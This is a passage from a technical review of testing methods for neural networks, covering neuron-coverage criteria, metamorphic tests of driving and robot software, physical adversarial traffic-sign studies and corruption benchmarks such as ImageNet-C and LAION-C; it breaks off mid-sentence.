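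Pei and colleagues also checked whether the coverage term makes the tests more varied. They measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its starting image. In one run on MNIST, switching the term on raised this distance from 237.9 to 283.3, raised neuron coverage from 69.4% to 70.6%, and cut the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. Distance seems a poor measure of diversity, because a thousand digits that the tool had all brightened heavily would be far from their starting images and still expose only one fault.

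### Finer criteria

Full neuron coverage was easy to reach. DeepXplore reached it on the ImageNet networks in under 46 seconds, from 35 starting photos, once Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Other researchers therefore proposed stricter criteria. DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues (2018), records the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data. One of its criteria divides that range into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. With ten sections, a neuron that ranges from 0 to 1 in training needs ten different outputs for full coverage, instead of one above 0.5. Other criteria count the neurons that the tests push outside their training range, or those that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

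In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted a criterion called MC/DC, which aviation guidance uses for the most critical flight software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. Suppose a program acts if (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. With b at 1 and c at 5, changing a from 5 to 2 reverses the decision, so this pair of tests demonstrates the effect of a. Sun and colleagues treated a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In their sign-sign coverage, a pair of inputs covers a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron switches too.

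### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack. For the resulting 100 networks, counting the originals, they computed eight coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and most of DeepGauge, and two measures of robustness. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes, and the CLEVER score estimates how large a perturbation must be to change its answer. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

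Dong and colleagues compared the measures by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust by that measure. Coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant.

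In this comparison, Dong and colleagues kept the test images fixed and varied the network, whereas a software tester has one program and wants to know which tests to add. In their second comparison, which is closer to a tester's task, they measured how much coverage rose when they added the adversarial examples to the test set, and how much more robust the network became after retraining. The two gains were unrelated for almost every criterion. The exception was the top-k criterion on CIFAR-10, where larger gains in coverage went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score.

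In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to projected gradient descent. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the term made the method worse at finding adversarial examples.

A count of wrong answers can mislead, because a hundred errors may have one cause. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore tried to count faults. They grouped misclassified images by visual features, correct class and predicted class, and treated each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on 85% of one group at a time. On average, the retrained network correctly classified 67% of the remaining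 images in that group, compared with 28% of those in other groups. The groups seem to separate different causes, though they overlap somewhat.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether the sets with higher coverage contained more faults. They ran the same comparison for geometric diversity, which doesn't involve the tested network. Instead, a separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Two similar images give nearly parallel arrows, which span less area than the arrows of two different images. For a set of images, the measure is the squared volume that the arrows span, det(V·Vᵀ), where each row of V is the list for one image.

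| Network and dataset | Correlation of geometric diversity with faults | Correlation of neuron coverage with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

Neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with faults in only two of these 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that coverage and faults are uncorrelated, which slightly overstates their results, since DeepGauge's top-k criterion reached significance in four of the 20. Geometric diversity performed better and more consistently, but a correlation of 0.3 is still a weak guide for choosing a test set.

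The comparison may also be biased in favour of diversity, because VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring diversity and for grouping the faults. A set of images spread out in those features might cover more fault groups for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by grouping all the test images, including correctly classified ones, and found that sets covering more of these groups did not contain more faults. This makes the bias less likely but does not rule it out.

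### Can retraining repair what coverage finds?

Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, which had found that raising coverage did not steadily improve a network. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of house-number images and a set of satellite images. They generated test images with DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool that applies random changes such as rotation, blurring and brightness shifts. They selected generated images that the network misclassified and that activated something new in it, then retrained the network on them over several rounds.

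Yang and colleagues also retrained networks on misclassified images that added no coverage. If coverage identifies more informative tests, the networks retrained on images that did add coverage should end up better. They found no significant difference between the two groups on eleven measures of quality. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so they could have missed a benefit, but only a small or erratic one.

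Gradient searches also caused significantly more errors than DeepHunter. But retraining on the images from gradient searches did not repair the errors DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell (p = 0.024). Yan and colleagues had attributed this to DeepHunter's rotation and blur, which the gradient methods do not use. Yang and colleagues tested that explanation by limiting DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, such as brightness, contrast or noise, and found that retraining on the gradient-search images did not repair its errors any better.

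This is probably the best evidence for coverage-driven testing, because it means that such tools find errors that a gradient search would miss. It is less clear whether coverage is the reason. A change in brightness shifts all the pixels together, whereas a gradient search changes each one separately within a tight limit, so the two methods could find different errors even if DeepHunter did not use coverage.

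### Why a neuron is a poor stand-in for a line of code

A defender of neuron coverage could point out that code coverage has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes titled "Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness". Programmers still find code coverage useful, because a test cannot expose a bug on a line that it never runs. By the same reasoning, a neuron that no test has activated might do something unexpected when a photo activates it, so low neuron coverage could serve as a warning.

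Many of a network's faults lie in how neurons combine, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. One photo of a face and one of a red car are enough to cover both neurons, even if no test photo shows a clown. Coverage therefore wouldn't reveal that ordinary test photos rarely include a red nose, although Pei and colleagues argued that it would.

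The network's answer also depends on how strong each output is, which coverage ignores once a neuron counts as activated. Suppose the five-neuron network answers "cow" whenever A exceeds B, and "horse" otherwise. Photo 1, with A at 0.9 and B at 0.7, gets "cow". A third photo, with A at 0.7 and B at 0.9, gets "horse", but it activates the same two neurons and so adds nothing to coverage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that software testers expect inputs that run the same code to succeed or fail together, and that adversarial examples break this expectation. The panda and its altered copy may well activate almost the same neurons.

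Repair also differs, because a retrained network may behave like a new model, as Dong and colleagues observe. Even a test set that exposed every fault in the old network would therefore give no assurance about the new one.

Stricter criteria might answer some of these objections. Dong and colleagues suspected that the existing ones were too weak to tell a robust network from a fragile one. Sun and colleagues' criteria do account for how one neuron affects another, but none of the comparisons by Dong, Aghababaeyan, Yang and their respective colleagues included them, so those negative results don't show whether stricter criteria would work better.

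However, Sun and colleagues' own worked example shows a problem with sign-sign coverage. Between two inputs, one neuron falls from 0.4 to 0 and switches off, and a neuron in the next layer switches off as its total falls from 0.8 to −14. They count this pair of neurons as covered because, in their view, the first independently affects the second. But the −14 comes entirely from a third neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. The criterion treats that neuron as unchanged because it counts both 0 and 2 as "on".

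## Driving systems tested with altered images, sensor data and road signs

DeepXplore works by making networks disagree, so it needs several networks trained for the same task. Two of its developers, Kexin Pei and Suman Jana, then helped build *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which can test a steering network on its own. It alters road photos in ways that shouldn't change where a car goes and checks whether the steering angle stays about the same. In a car, other software may correct the network's mistakes or make them worse, so testing the network alone can make the car seem more or less safe than it is.

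### A tolerance for the steering angle

Tian and colleagues tested three networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth in Udacity's self-driving challenge. They changed the brightness and contrast of the input photos, blurred them, and added rain or fog with Photoshop filters. They also shifted, scaled, slanted and rotated the images to imitate a camera in a slightly different position.

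The simplest metamorphic relation would require exactly the same angle for both photos. But a car can take a bend safely at slightly different angles, so this rule would cause many false alarms. Tian and colleagues instead allowed an error that depended on how accurate the network already was:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the angle a human driver chose in the original scene, and θₜ is the network's angle for the altered photo. MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered photos. The tester chooses λ, and a higher value allows larger errors.

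Tian and colleagues rescaled the steering angles from a range of 25° left to 25° right to a range of −1 to 1. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so a λ of 5 allowed a squared error of up to 0.30. This corresponds to an error of about 0.55, or 13.7° if the MSE is in the same rescaled units. Suppose the driver steered 3° to the right. If Chauffeur returns 12° to the right for a foggy copy of the photo, it is 9° off and passes, but if it returns 11° to the left, it is 14° off and fails.

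A tolerance of 13.7° is more than half the largest steering angle in the data. The tolerance is also larger for less accurate networks. By the same arithmetic, Rambo, with an MSE of 0.05, is allowed an error of up to 12.5°, while Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, is allowed up to 17.7°. A fixed limit in degrees would have held all three networks to the same standard.

The number of errors that Tian and colleagues counted depended heavily on λ, as these totals for the three networks show:

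| λ | Simple changes (brightness, blur, shifts and so on) | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

For the simple changes, they also applied a filter. A photo rotated by 30° may require a different steering angle, so they kept only the types and strengths of change for which the network's average error stayed close to its original value. This removes many unfair tests, but it makes the choice of tests depend partly on the network being tested. If a harmless change in brightness made a network fail on nearly every photo, the average error would jump and the filter would discard the change.

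With λ set to 5, there were 6,339 errors in total, including 820 from a search that combined changes to activate new neurons. Rambo made 4,112 of the errors (65%) in fog, and many of these probably share a cause.

Tian and colleagues reviewed the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. The rate was 8% for the simple changes and under 1% for fog. They acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. They also checked only the reported errors, so the review does not measure how many dangerous steering angles fell within the tolerance.

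### Laser points that made obstacles disappear

Many self-driving cars also carry a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. A lidar can return more than a million points per second, so it is hard for a person to check whether software has interpreted them correctly. In 2018, software testers avoided this problem by using a metamorphic relation to test Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software.

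Apollo uses a detailed map to find the area where cars can drive and discards the lidar points outside it. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and another component draws a box around each one. The testers reasoned that a few extra points outside the drivable area, such as an insect or sensor noise might cause, should never make an obstacle inside it disappear. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in the original cloud and O′ the set it finds after the addition, then

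O ⊆ O′

so every obstacle in O must also be in O′.

For each number of added points, the testers picked 1,000 random frames from Baidu's recordings, scattered the points at random outside the drivable area, and ran the software on each frame with and without them.

| Points added | Frames in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

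A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1% of the total. In one frame, the system stopped detecting a pedestrian after the testers added ten points. In another, it stopped detecting three cars after the testers added 1,000.

The true number of violations may be higher, because the testers compared only the number of obstacles Apollo found. If a pedestrian disappeared and a non-existent car appeared, the obstacle count would stay the same and the frame would pass the test. Apollo should have discarded the added points before they reached the network, so the fault could be in the map filter or in a later step. Baidu's engineers confirmed the problem and suggested further training on more varied data.

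The testers reported the fault eight days before a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber used its own software, so the result is not evidence about the cause of the crash.

Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to Apollo's camera software in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*. They found that its obstacle detection became inconsistent when they changed the brightness of particular regions of a scene.

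In the lidar test, an obstacle disappeared in 2.7% of frames, but the test left out Apollo's tracker, which follows each obstacle from one frame to the next. The tracker might retain a pedestrian who goes undetected in a single frame, so the share of pedestrians that a moving car would miss could be much lower.

### From a wrong output to a failed drive

DeepTest and the lidar test are offline tests, in which the software processes recorded data and its output doesn't affect its next input. In an online test, the software drives a real or simulated car, so each steering command affects the next image.

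An error can therefore matter more or less online than offline, depending on how long it lasts. At 20 images per second, a steering angle that is 15° off for one image lasts a twentieth of a second, and the next command may correct it. A steady error of 2° would easily pass DeepTest's rule but could gradually take the car out of its lane.

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco consider offline tests inadequate for revealing failures of the whole system. They cite, among others, two studies by Haq, Shin and colleagues: *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

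Their own benchmark includes both kinds of test. They collected 38 types of perturbation from earlier work and removed those that made a scene unrealistic or impossible to drive in, such as mirror images. They set the maximum strength of each type just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene, and divided the range into five levels. The online tests also limited how long a perturbation could take, because a slow one delays the steering. Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds per image, nearly three times the limit, so they left it out.

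The offline test used SegFormer, a model that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or vehicle. The model was scored by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to a category, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If the model marks 80 pixels as road, the correct answer marks 100, and 60 are in both, the score is 60/120, or 0.5.

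For the online test, a network called DAVE-2 controlled the steering and speed of a simulated car. It drove ten roads at each of the five levels, or 50 drives per perturbation, in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Without perturbations, it completed every road in both simulators.

| Perturbation | Offline score | Completed drives, Udacity | Completed drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
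| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |

Impulse noise, one of the most damaging perturbations offline, hardly affected the drives. Changing the contrast had no effect on the offline score, but with this change the car failed on almost half of its drives in Donkey Car. The offline scores were therefore a poor guide to which perturbations mattered for the lane-keeping system.

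But the offline and online tests used different models for different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting a model in a car. SegFormer may just be more sensitive to noise than DAVE-2. A fairer comparison would measure DAVE-2's steering errors on recorded images and then let the same network drive.

The two simulators also gave very different results. Snow caused 35 failures in 50 drives in Udacity and two in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because Udacity includes wheel friction when it models a car's movement, while Donkey Car uses a simpler calculation. But they also trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 for each simulator, so the copies may have learned to rely on different features. Passing a test in one simulator is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another or on a real road.

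Online tests can also expose failures that an image score cannot measure. With increased saturation, all 27 failed drives in Donkey Car ran out of time, and none left the road. With one kind of random noise, the car in Udacity completed 86% of its drives, and a test that checked only for completion would have passed them. But a measure of the car's sideways wobble rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 further on perturbed images and tested it on 15 new roads. In simulated fog, it left the road 6 times, down from 12 before the extra training. In clear weather, it also left the road less often, but its wobble more than doubled.

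### Altered road signs and commercial cars

A perturbation can also be a physical change to an object, photographed from many distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign. People could still read the sign, but one classifier identified it as a different sign, which the researchers had chosen in advance, in every lab photo and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

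Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built and trained themselves, so they had full access to the networks. A classifier also receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that such signs would not fool ordinary detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and that they had since extended their method to the YOLO detector.

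*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial system using adversarial traffic signs. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car, but a test on one car can't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three published attacks designed to stop a car from recognising a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they designed the altered signs using two publicly available detectors and hoped the signs would also work on the cars.

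One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each pair with three attacks and two detectors, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked in all three runs of the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for their altered signs on other research models.

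That 51.6% is a fairer comparison than Eykholt and colleagues' 84.8%, which came from a network they had full access to. Their attack had carried over to other research models only 18.9% of the time, but it produced one of the two successes. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the four cars.

### How a car's memory can hide an error

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing detected signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign every time. These three keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

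To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection during the whole approach. Wang and colleagues divided the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch *j*, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

If an attack succeeds 50% of the time in each of five stretches, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a success rate of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Most earlier studies would have averaged the five rates and reported 50%. On a research detector that the attacker had full access to, the formula reduced the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' attack from 56.8% to 6.6%.

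Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A single false detection is then enough, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

With the same five rates of 50%, the chance that a fake sign is detected at least once is about 97%. A feature that makes real signs harder to hide therefore makes fake signs more effective. Wang and colleagues didn't test fake signs on the four cars.

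Both formulas assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. That is doubtful, because the stickers and the network are the same throughout. If an attack either worked or failed for the whole approach, a 50% success rate in each of five stretches would mean the sign was hidden throughout the approach half the time, not 3% of the time.

Memory also doesn't explain the results on the real cars very well. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car the attacks fooled had memory. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that signs designed to fool one network often don't fool another. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be a major factor.

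The attacks might have worked more often at normal speeds, at least on the three cars with memory. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 mph, it would take under four. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 80% of one-second stretches, independently of each other. It would hide the sign throughout a 22-second approach less than 1% of the time, but throughout a four-second approach about 41% of the time.

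### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers have begun to apply the same tests to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return motor commands. The usual oracle for the instruction "Pick the apple" checks only whether the robot is holding the apple at the end, not whether it hit something on the way.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compared the paths of a robot's hand. In three invariance tests, they replaced the verb in the robot's instruction with a synonym, added an object far from the target, or slightly changed the lighting. In two sensitivity tests, they told the robot not to pick up the apple, or moved the apple.

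They measured the difference between two paths by the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, both free to vary their speed but not to turn back. The distance is the shortest leash that would let both reach the end. When the target moves by a distance Δp, the relation requires

α · Δp ≤ d ≤ β · Δp

where d is the Fréchet distance between the old and new paths, and the tester chooses α and β. With α at 0.5 and β at 1.5, for instance, moving the apple by 10 centimetres should change the path by between 5 and 15 centimetres. A smaller change suggests that the robot is still reaching for the old position, and a larger one that it is moving erratically.

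Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 pairs of tests on five models, with two simulated robots and four tasks. The relations exposed several kinds of failure, including some in which the robot completed its task. The researchers recommend using the relations alongside the usual oracle, with carefully chosen thresholds, since even identical instructions can produce slightly different paths. The relation for "Don't pick the apple" is especially weak on its own because it only requires a different path, so a robot that knocked the apple off the table would pass.

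In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested models that an underwater robot might use to find rubbish. Their tool, MetaVLM, combines up to six small changes to an image, including rotations of up to 5° and zooms of up to 30%. It searches for the smallest changes that alter the model's answer the most.

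MetaVLM scores the size of a change to an image by dividing each adjustment by its maximum and adding the results. A 3° rotation scores 3/5, or 0.6, and a 15% zoom scores 0.5, for a total of 1.1. MetaVLM also scores how much the model's answer changes. The BLIP model was asked to list and count what it saw, and a difference of *x* in a category's count scores x/(x + 1). If the answer changes from one animal to three and from one piece of rubbish to none, the score is 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the combinations of adjustments with the best trade-offs between the two scores and varies them to produce new ones.

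Yousaf and colleagues compared MetaVLM with random search on 30 underwater photos that BLIP had classified correctly. They conclude that MetaVLM was significantly more effective, both for BLIP and for CLIP, a model that returns a confidence score for each category. With BLIP, however, random search found significantly better trade-offs on at least four of the 30 photos, and on others there was no significant difference.

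Some of the violations may also be false alarms. Zooming in can push a fish at the edge of the photo out of view, and BLIP would then be right to count one fewer. At the strictest setting, a change of one percentage point in CLIP's confidence counted as a violation, though such a small change might never affect what the robot does. The tests used still photos without a robot, so they don't show whether a wrong count would make a robot leave rubbish behind or pick up a plant.

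## ImageNet-C and TestifAI: suites of blur, weather and other corruptions

Researchers testing driving systems mostly chose their own perturbations, strengths and tolerances, which makes their results hard to compare. A fixed suite avoids this problem by giving every classifier the same altered images. It is also the most similar to a regression suite, because a team can rerun it after each retraining and compare scores.

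Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, which became the standard suite for image classifiers. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photos:

| Group | Corruptions | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | A photo taken in low light |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A camera that moves quickly |
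| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice crystals on the lens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saving a file at low quality |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so every photo appears in 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich treat the changes as leaving the correct label intact, so the photo's original label serves as the oracle for all 75.

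### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's errors by those of AlexNet. For a corruption c, with E(s, c) as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five levels. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the photos at the five levels of fog, and a newer network misclassifies 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The sums are 350 and 265, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 265/350, or 76%. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

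A network can get a low mCE just by making fewer errors on all photos, including unaltered ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which first subtracts the error on unaltered photos at each level. If that error is 44% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network, fog adds 350 − 5 × 44 = 130 points to AlexNet's total and 265 − 5 × 24 = 145 to the newer network's. The relative corruption error is 145/130, or 112%. The newer network is still right more often in fog, but fog raises its error rate more than AlexNet's.

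The real figures are similar. ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of unaltered photos, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7% and its relative mCE was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs, and that most of the apparent gain came from better accuracy on ordinary photos.

That conclusion depends on relative error, a measure somewhat biased against accurate networks. If a corruption were so severe that both networks got every photo wrong, ResNet-50's error would rise by 76.1 percentage points and AlexNet's by 56.5. The relative error would be 135%, even though the two networks would be equally useless. A value slightly above 100% is therefore weak evidence that the newer design is more fragile.

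The suite did reveal differences that ordinary accuracy did not show. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on unaltered photos (25.6%), but it had a lower mCE (73.4%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8%). A developer choosing between them by ordinary accuracy would have picked ResNet-50, which performed worse on corrupted images.

### An average instead of a search

Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation a search can find for each photo, whereas ImageNet-C averages over changes that are the same for every network. A network that correctly classifies 70 of a photo's 75 versions is right 93% of the time on that photo, but a worst-case rule applied to the same versions would count the photo as a failure.

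The average error is the better guide when no attacker is choosing the conditions. Measuring it also requires no gradients, so masked gradients can't produce a false pass. But it matches the error rate in use only if the suite has the same mix of corruptions as the images the model will receive. ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruption types equal weight, while an indoor camera may never photograph snow and may compress every image.

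A network that is vulnerable to adversarial noise can still give stable answers when an image changes gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken with a better search for adversarial noise. They used ImageNet-P, a companion suite that tests invariance. It turns each photo into a sequence of more than 30 frames that change very gradually, for example by sliding one pixel at a time, and measures how often the network's answer changes between frames. On a version with small images, the defence cut that rate by 41%.

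Networks without that defence were surprisingly unstable. As a photo gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames, or almost five times in 30 steps.

Neither suite tests for a background shortcut, because none of the corruptions moves the cow off the grass.

### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

Corruption suites can also reveal differences between networks with similar ordinary accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photos with the same program. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos, at 75.9% with a spread of about 0.11 points. Their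 performance differed substantially on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, which means that training can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They illustrate it with an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 both give a rate of 0.1, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But in their model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 1.5%.

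This differs from the usual account of shortcuts, in which relying on the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Any accurate model trained on those photos would tend to use the ink, so 50 copies should all fail in a similar way. If the copies fail differently, both better and worse models were consistent with the data, and the seed helped determine which one the developer got. This also means that a more robust model need not be less accurate on ordinary photos.

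A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested. A team that retrains with a new seed and gets the same accuracy still has to rerun the suite. A small difference in mCE between two designs may also be due to the seeds, and testers need several trained copies of each design to tell.

### When the training photos contain the corruptions

Training a classifier on ImageNet-C's own fog and blur would spoil the suite as a test of unfamiliar conditions, whereas a programmer may repair a program until it passes a regression suite. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged such training and supplied four extra corruptions for developers to use during development. They cited earlier work in which training on one kind of blur was not enough to help with other kinds.

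Their rule became hard to keep once developers trained models on billions of web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that a good score on ImageNet-C may now reflect exposure to such corruptions in training rather than an ability to handle new ones. They searched LAION-400M, one of a family of very large collections of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found similar pictures.

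Li and colleagues also compared the collections by the Fréchet inception distance, which uses a network's internal features to measure how different two sets of images are. The distance was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, but about 70 between LAION and their own new suite. They count models' lower scores on the new suite as further evidence that it is less familiar, but this evidence is weaker because a test can be hard without being new.

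A model trained on many blurred photos may handle blur well, and a team whose cameras blur can still rely on its blur score. But after a model has trained on the suite's corruptions, its scores are no longer useful evidence of how it will handle changes that nobody foresaw.

LAION-C therefore uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. Li and colleagues sorted ImageNet photos into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and kept 273 photos for each. Applying each distortion at five levels produced 131,040 images. In a laboratory experiment, 19 people each classified 600 distorted images. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and they received bonus payments for high scores.

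The table shows the accuracy of the best model overall (a large classifier called EVA-G), OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o, and the human participants. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photos of matching colour replace the tiles of the image | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
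| Vertical lines: short strokes redraw the image | 53.6% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched: strips of the image and its colours shift sideways | 70.8% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares become alternately lighter and darker | 97.2% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes: up to 1,000 shapes cover the image | 81.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers: up to 1,200 small pieces of other photos cover the image | 53.4% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
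| Average | 67.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show what newer ones can do. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

Li and colleagues describe the result as a shift from humans outperforming models to the best models matching or beating the best humans. EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, and on mosaics and glitched images the best human still beat every model listed. Each participant did two sets of five blocks, with one distortion per set, so the "best human" average must combine results from different people.

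The lead on covered images may not show that a model is good at recognising objects either. At the highest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that some models take a shortcut and recognise what is left of the background. They didn't test this directly, for instance by moving the objects to other backgrounds. If they are right, the model that relies most on the background, such as the grass around a cow, could get the best score.

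The pattern of mistakes also suggests that models and people use different features. Li and colleagues measured error consistency,

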